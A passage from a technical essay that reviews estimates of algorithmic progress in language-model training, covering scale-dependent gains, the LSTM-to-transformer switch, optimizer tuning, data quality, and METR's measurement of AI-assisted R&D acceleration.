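| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

A lower k raises the estimated yearly rate in two ways. If added compute improves capability less, more of the observed progress must have come from b, and matching each unit of b takes more compute. The estimate is so sensitive that even rounding matters. For LLaMA 3.1, the values rounded to two digits give exp(0.40/0.12), or 28, while Ho and colleagues list 20. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume that k is constant, although some innovations may help large training runs more than small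 ones.

### Lines through the record-setters

The line-drawing method gives higher figures. Aaron Scher applied it in 2025 to models released since 2023, using an index of ten benchmarks and a separate line for each capability level. Epoch AI lists the median of these lines as 16 times a year. A weighted average gives nearly 60, because a few lines are extremely steep. Taking other evidence into account, Scher guessed 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

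A trend line fitted to only a handful of points can give a badly wrong rate. One of Scher's levels gave a rate of 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million times a year. The difference arose because xAI, which made Grok, had used more compute for the same result, not because OpenAI had become that much better at training models since Grok 4 appeared.

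One critic objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove Scher's result. Both used so much compute for what they could do that the models that later matched them look like great advances. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted how far they had moved the average. Doubts also remained because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and reasoning models reach high scores partly by using more compute when they answer. Scher and the critic then forecast the compute saving over the following year at one capability level. Scher's central figure was 20-fold and the critic's was about 13-fold. They agreed that three times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

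### Catching up and pushing forward

Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much the best models improve because of better methods, for a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress can be measured directly by comparing the training compute of the first model to reach a level with that of later ones. There is no such direct evidence for frontier progress, because nobody trains models using old methods and today's amounts of compute.

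Catching up can be faster for several reasons. Followers know that the goal is reachable, they may learn how the leader got there, and they can train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not help the owner of the best model surpass it. The starting point also matters. If the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently, as Grok 4 did, the next one makes progress look fast even if it uses no new ideas.

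Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell sharply, but they attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the top of the range to compute. In January 2023, Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 10²³·¹ FLOP, passed 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for lucky guesses. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did the same with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in the study's first and last periods, the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute alone predicted a rise of 2.9. Shared progress and OpenAI's better methods predicted another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 fell well short of what OpenAI's other models would suggest.

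This comparison depends heavily on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so the study used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 5,000 times Llama 2's compute. That looks high, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs had likely passed 10²⁶ by 2025. If GPT-4.5 had used 10²⁶, compute would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two thirds, at the same slope. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without models whose compute estimates came from that source, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

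The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues also attributed most of the improvement, between 60% and 95%, to compute. The Rosetta Stone figures imply something closer to an even split. One likely reason for the difference is that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering. In the Rosetta Stone data, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

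Even the Rosetta Stone method gives two rates, depending on which models count as the frontier. The sixfold figure is for the most capable models. For the models with the highest b, which get the most out of their compute at any size, the central estimate is 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Forecasting what the leading labs will build requires a rate based on the most capable models. To forecast how soon others can build the same thing, one needs a catch-up rate and should state how efficient the first model was.

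### A guess of ten, and a wide interval

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. Together, their intervals spanned a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Ho had also recalculated the 2024 study's interval with newer data. It widened from roughly 2–6 to 1.5–64, while the central figure stayed at 3.

Ho's own best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most of the statistical estimates, partly because it counts all training compute, including the later stages in which developers train a language model to follow instructions and reason. Little public data exists on how much compute those stages use, so earlier estimates mostly describe the first stage. Ho presents the number as a personal judgment that might change from day to day.

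Simple comparisons between models give some support for a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, and comparing the two with other GPT models implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. A similar comparison casts doubt on Ho's central figure of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are not very different. Ho suggests that the explanation is better training data and a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Experiments on small models support the role of these innovations, which would mean that part of the measured rate comes from the growth of compute itself.

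Papers from later in 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, still uses the 8.4-month halving time for the first stage of training. The choice of rate matters over a few years. A training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²³ in five years at a 3-fold yearly improvement, and 10²¹ at a 10-fold one.

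### Whether AI has changed the pace

All these rates cover a period when people did nearly all the research, but that has begun to change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection reports one sign of this among the people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They completed very large programming tasks on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later. More code does not necessarily mean faster algorithmic progress, so changes in the models themselves are better evidence.

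METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that. Staff at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on tasks with a clear definition of success, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

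METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the all-developer estimate may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

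Converting an acceleration in capability into an acceleration in compute savings magnifies every uncertainty. In the Rosetta Stone figures, compute supplied about 0.25 of the 0.55 units gained each year. If that contribution stays the same while total growth speeds up by a factor of 1.4, b must rise by 0.52 a year, which gives a yearly rate of exp(0.52/0.168), or about 22. With a factor of 1.9, b rises by 0.79 and the rate is about 110. The yearly rate would therefore rise from 6 to between 22 and 110, depending on which models the analyst includes. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because they assume that a slope fitted to old Llama models still holds and that a trend across all developers describes Anthropic.

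Capability growth has also sped up before, at a time when AI did little of the research. Ho and colleagues found a break in their index's trend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They link the faster growth to reasoning models, although the break came some months before the first of these. On artificial data with no acceleration, their test falsely detected one 38% of the time. If the break was real, the acceleration at Anthropic would be in addition to an earlier doubling of the growth rate, because METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after the break.

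Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares METR's estimate with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that it already has. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts of automated AI research earlier, largely because of the same estimate.

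AI companies could settle much of this, because they know the training compute of their own models and can run old and new methods side by side. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they already re-measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results.

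## Savings that grow with scale and depend on the baseline

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress implies that efficiency rises at the same pace for training runs of every size. If some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs, part of the measured progress comes from growth in compute, and the rate would fall if that growth stopped.

### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose two methods do equally well with 10¹⁵ FLOP. Beyond that, the old method halves its reducible loss with every 10,000-fold increase in compute, and the new method does so with every 100-fold increase. With 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method has halved its loss once. The old method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 100. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new method has halved its loss twice. The old method needs 10²³ FLOP to match that, so the gain is 10,000, even though neither method has changed.

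On logarithmic axes, a constant gain would make the two lines parallel. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between them widens as compute grows. In symbols, let the reducible loss fall as C^(−α_old) for the old method and C^(−α_new) for the new one. A run of K FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute E proportional to K^(α_new/α_old), and the gain is

E/K ∝ K^(α_new/α_old − 1)

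If the two exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every level of compute. In the example, the new exponent is twice the old one, so the gain grows in direct proportion to compute.

### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions lay behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated from published models. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with alternatives, mostly older ones, one at a time. Then they compared the compute that each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach, which a modern transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. The current version of their paper, from November 2026, gives these gains:

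| Newer component | What it does | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block | Rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training stable | RMSNorm after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Adapts the step size to each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network where each token stands in the text | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
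| SwiGLU | Applies a nonlinear function within each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales by size alone | LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The figures also depend on the experimental setup. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with the length of the text, and their models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

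The full modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Nearly all of the excess comes from the four transformer components described earlier, whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 but which yielded only 1.33 together. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for nearly the same gain in both totals, 6.1 in the predicted one (21.7 ÷ 3.55) and 5.9 in the measured one (7.9 ÷ 1.33).

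The shortfall may come from overlap as well as from the poor fit between old and new parts. If two parts solve the same problem, the second adds little. Either way, published improvements that were each tested alone against a recent model will achieve less together than their separate results suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues then took rough figures from other papers for improvements they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which could be too high because it combines gains that were estimated separately. Even so, the 22,000 from published models is 290 times what small experiments can explain.

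### Extending the curves to 2023

To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, at a dozen or more sizes each. A "retro" transformer, with the four older components put back, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer had therefore changed the exponent far more than years of refinements to the transformer had.

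With these exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as K^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 (equivalent to the total loss of 5.3 used before) and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5.

The correction that Hoffmann's team made to Kaplan's advice on model size and data also saves more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues used the loss formula that Hoffmann's team had published to calculate how much compute the older advice wastes. The two recommendations coincide at around 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a developer following the older advice would waste only about a fifth of the compute. The newer advice gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and by the same formula the gain would be more than 40-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. These numbers rely on the formula as published, which had flaws that Besiroglu's team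 later corrected. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that researchers took until 2022 to notice the mistake in part because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues put these pieces together at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training budget in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
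|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's advice | 352 |
| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The total is slightly below the product of the factors because the factors are rounded. Since the factors multiply, the researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. The switch from the LSTM accounts for 72% of the progress on that scale, and the two scale-dependent changes, including that switch, account for 88%. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain per year from 2012 to 2023. It is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

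How well the two totals agree depends on the compute budget chosen. Chinchilla was trained in 2022 with 44 times as much compute, and at that budget the same curves imply a gain of more than 10,000-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain is only about 20-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues note is less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Saying that algorithms improved 3,360-fold therefore makes sense only for training runs of a certain size.

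The extrapolation is also very long, because the largest models in these experiments took around 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, some five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence is probably important but describes an earlier version of the calculation as "heroically extrapolating". Ho also notes that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale, in which case the lines would bend somewhere in the untested range.

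Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total saving is to the scaling exponents by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they changed only the exponents. The narrower range is fairer, because the wider one also assumes losses that differ from those they measured, but its upper end is still more than 70 times its lower end.

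Revisions to the paper show the same sensitivity. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes the first version's estimates as a gain of 21,400 at the compute levels of 2025, or 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The current curves give roughly 7,000 to 8,000 at 10²³ FLOP, the budget that the first version used for 2025, and between 90 and 160 at 10¹⁸. The first version's estimate near the range of the experiments still falls within the current range, while the estimate far from the experiments has fallen by a factor of about three.

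The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. In all of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total.

### Slopes that come from tuning

A method can also appear to scale badly because researchers did not adjust its settings as the models grew. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW shrank from 1.4-fold in smaller models to 1.1-fold in larger models.

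Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that an optimizer's advantage at scale depends on how its settings are adjusted as the model grows. They worked out how the learning rate should change with a network's width and depth, and made weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters toward zero, inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can shift the estimated compute by 40%, which is enough to hide a 1.4-fold speedup.

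Both experiments may be right. Wen's team searched carefully for the best settings for models of up to about 500 million parameters, but extrapolated the settings for the largest models. Their figure of 1.1 also comes from models trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, while Qiu's team developed its rules for compute-optimal training. Still, a trend that depends on how researchers choose the learning rate is weak evidence about the optimizer.

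The same doubt applies to the LSTM, since most of the 3,360-fold gain depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes and fitting a curve through the best ones. But each trial used only 5% of the full amount of text, and the best learning rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Most other settings stayed the same at every size. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size and had a flatter curve, so they had not simply picked the wrong depth.

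Researchers have been wrong about such comparisons before. They long thought that SGD was inherently much worse than Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used some of those settings and still measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW, though the slopes of the two curves hardly differed. If better settings for the LSTM closed even a quarter of the difference in slope between it and the transformer, the total gain would fall from 3,360 to 485.

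### Innovations tested at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort innovations by how they respond to scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it brings similar gains in small and large runs, and compute-dependent if it brings large gains in large runs but little benefit, or even harm, in small ones. Drawing on published results, they put the transformer, mixture-of-experts networks and two changes to attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, in the compute-dependent group. The compute-independent group contains rotary encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention, which reorganizes the same arithmetic so chips spend less time moving data.

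Most of the large gains were in the compute-dependent group. For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well at translation as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of more than 20-fold. A larger version took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and matched a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of about 50-fold.

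These figures provide a rough check on the LSTM extrapolation at budgets well above those of its experiments. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the retro transformer imply a gain of about 90 times at the smaller budget and 175 times at the larger. The published gains are lower, but they also roughly double between the smaller and the larger model. The comparison is loose because the task was different and the older systems were not plain LSTMs. At least one was an ensemble, which combines several models and uses a lot of compute to reach a given score.

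The group also ran its own tests with nanoGPT, Karpathy's compact program for training GPT-2-style models. It trained models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and measured how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
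| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored information between parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens when processing each token. Both made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as before. Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their scheme. The support may be stronger than their figures suggest. In the larger model, both variants reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition, so some of the entries must be wrong.

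The innovations that the paper classes as compute-independent fit the scheme less well. Their combined gain, which the paper highlights as up to 3.5, fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the results do not show a gain that stays constant across scales. But the two sizes are too close together to show whether the decline continues, and the runs stopped after about a twelfth of the 600,000 steps that full training takes.

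The combined gain is close to the product of the separate ones. For the smaller model, 1.06 × 1.84 × 1.87 is 3.65, against a measured 3.48, and for the larger one the product is 1.92, against 1.80. Gundlach's team found a much wider gap, 3.55 against 1.33. One likely reason is that Sanderson's group added improvements to a basic model, while Gundlach's removed them from a finished one. The two groups also tested different components, so their experiments don't establish a general discount for overlapping gains.

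The labels also mix several meanings of scale. Multi-query attention counts as compute-dependent mainly because it makes large models more efficient to run, although it saves almost no training compute (a gain of about 1-fold). The upper estimate for mixture-of-experts networks, 11-fold, comes from comparing the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. The finding that the most valuable innovations need scale is plausible, but it relies more on single figures from different papers than on measurements of how savings change with scale.

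If the best ideas look unimpressive in small tests, researchers with little compute may overlook them. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, draws this conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and reports an objection from Tom Davidson. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale. On that view, finding such ideas takes a lot of compute, but not a full-sized training run.

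### The choice of reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency gains for a hypothetical developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute, and changes nothing else. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

The gain over the LSTM grows with compute K as K^0.39, so if compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or 1.63, each year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts networks save the same factor of 2 over dense ones at every scale, so that saving does not grow with compute. The 63% annual growth is how much more compute an LSTM would need each year to keep up, but the developer was never going to use an LSTM and has not learned anything new about training models.

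*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how this affects estimates from published models. Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only makes its models bigger. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, estimates from the standard method will include an extra 39% of algorithmic progress a year over those seven years, even though no algorithm improved after the switch.

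The zero in the example is probably wrong for real mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, with up to 28 billion parameters. They tuned dense and mixture-of-experts networks separately and found that the saving grows with compute as a power law. It also grows as the network uses a smaller share of its experts, the blocks of parameters it chooses from for each token. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a network that uses about 3% of its experts.

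They tested this with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that took about seven times as much compute to train. This confirms the size of the gain at one budget, but a single pair of models cannot show that the gain grows. Forethought cites another study that also found a growing advantage, but a much larger one, at 20-fold with only 10²⁰ FLOP. Both estimates suggest that a constant factor of 2 is too low for large runs.

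If so, the developer's models would also improve from year to year when measured against dense transformers. But the growth would again be zero when measured against an earlier mixture-of-experts design with the same slope. When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress for a single series of models depends on the reference algorithm.

A claim that "efficiency grows threefold a year" is therefore incomplete until it names the reference algorithm and the amount of compute, and says whether that amount is held fixed or grows over time. Published rates for the whole field mostly describe growing compute, so they combine new ideas with the rising value of old ones. They can't tell a developer with a fixed budget what to expect. Nor does steady growth against an old baseline guarantee that next year's methods will be any better than today's, as Gundlach and colleagues stress. (For the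 same reason, a limit on compute might also slow measured algorithmic progress.)

Scale dependence probably doesn't fully explain the high published rates. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left out post-training, the later stages of training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, also works better at scale, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. But nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before the Epoch AI article, even though training compute grew little. Gains that depend on growing compute can't account for that, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

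## Better data and distillation inside the measured gain

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include any improvement that compute does not explain, such as improvement from better training data. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, a developer who trains a network on twice as much text uses twice the compute, so the estimates attribute the resulting improvement to compute. But a developer who replaces spam with the same amount of text from textbooks uses no more compute, so any improvement counts as algorithmic progress even though the algorithm is the same.

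The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs and puts training dataset growth at 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this rate by the growth rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency would count data twice, because compute already includes the number of tokens and algorithmic efficiency usually includes their quality.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers this the best case for that view and repeats its main evidence. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic (written by another model), tailored to the tasks they want their models to do well. They also pay a lot for data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion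 by August 2025. Small models such as Microsoft's Phi series, whose developers relied on synthetic text, did well for their size. Outsiders have trouble seeing such gains because developers rarely train a new, large model on old data.

This evidence is indirect, because spending on data suggests that companies find it valuable but does not show how much compute it saves. Ho also notes that some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. The experiments by Gundlach's team do not settle the matter either. They explained only part of the gain estimated from published models. Better data could explain the rest, but Fogelson, a co-author, has said that the team does not claim it must. The team also measured loss on a fixed collection of text, where data chosen to raise test scores may bring little benefit.

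### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Patel (2026) doubted that AI systems had become much better at learning from each example, and thought developers had mostly widened and improved the data. Three months later, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the contributions of better learning and better data separately.

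For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, meaning the network's design, optimizer, starting values, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The first dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

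Loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair measure, because a model is best at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. The researchers instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated some runs with different random seeds.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change from 2019 to 2025 data increased compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and the change in recipes increased it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

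*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an earlier, similar split, which it presents only as plausible. It divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 8 for better data. The experiment provides firmer support for the idea and suggests that data played a somewhat larger role.

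Patel and Han's result is consistent with the finding that the switch from LSTMs to transformers brought most of the gain between 2012 and 2023. They start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the switch came before the period they measure.

### Why the two gains do not multiply to the total

Patel and Han also estimate that data and recipes together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They acknowledge in a footnote that the joint rate is not the product of the two separate gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold. Yet they also conclude that the two effects are mostly independent, which would seem to imply a joint gain of about 44-fold.

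Their evidence for independence is a simple model that predicts each benchmark score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the dataset. The model explains 88% of the variance in scores. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if each extra point always takes the same proportional increase in compute. With better data or a better recipe, the same proportional increase may add more points, or fewer.

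An additive model can also explain most of the variance in scores when the gains overlap a good deal. Suppose that scores rise with the logarithm of efficiency, and that a model built with 2019 data and a 2019 recipe has an efficiency of 1. Using 2025 data raises that to 12, using the 2025 recipe raises it to 3.7, and using both raises it to 15, about a third of the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. The newer recipe therefore improves efficiency 3.7-fold with the old data but only 1.25-fold with the new. An additive model still explains 94% of the variance across these four combinations, because most of the variance comes from the large effect of data, which an additive model captures easily.

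The mismatch could also have other causes. The 88% comes from models trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one run for each combination, while the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 apply at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A yearly rate fitted through seven years can also differ from a comparison of the first year with the last. It is unclear from the results how much each of these matters. The 15-fold figure is the safer total because it measures data and recipes improving together, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give a total three times as large.

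A yearly rate of 1.57 is well below most estimates for the whole field. But Patel and Han tested only public recipes and data in small runs, and left out post-training.

### What might change in larger runs

Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models. Junk data uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may have enough capacity to learn from the useful data despite the junk. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times.

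*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports part of this. The researchers trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP and selected web pages that resembled the practice questions of standard benchmarks. Training on these pages was 2.1 times as compute-efficient as training on a leading filtered dataset and 4.7 times as efficient as training on unfiltered data. The best share of pages to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, though the last figure is an extrapolation beyond their largest runs. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in a similar test with a different filter, after allowing for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement.

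Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and asked whether large models need filters at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest kept 2.1% of the tokens. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample beat all five once training had repeated the text enough times. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually helped such a model.

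This took a lot of compute. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake using one standard filter only at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the prediction is right, the filter would still help at that scale, which is 2,000 times below the crossing point. The prediction is uncertain because their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens.

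The amount of data works in the opposite direction. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains more than that, so at this scale the 2019 dataset is worse than modern ones but large enough. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would have taken more than 150 passes through OpenWebText. In a run of that size, the advantage of modern datasets could be far greater than 12-fold because of their size alone.

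The data gain also depends on the test. When the researchers who selected pages by their similarity to benchmarks targeted the same benchmarks they used for scoring, the models improved on those tests but lost some broader ability. Pages selected for 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the existing datasets on the original ten, so the gain didn't come only from fitting the test. Some of Patel and Han's 12-fold gain may likewise come from text that has become more similar to the questions in OLMES.

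Small experiments probably understate the value of recipes. Patel and Han argue that recipe research has mainly made it possible to use more compute, by keeping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Millidge makes the same argument in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One example is QK norm, which limits the scores a transformer uses to weight earlier tokens. In large models, these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. QK norm barely changes a small model's loss but is vital for training a large one.

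A change that helps only large training runs would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in a small test. At the largest scale, the old recipe might fail to train no matter how much compute it used, and the gain would be undefined. So the two-thirds share for data describes public methods in small runs, and there is no good way to convert it into a share for a leading company.

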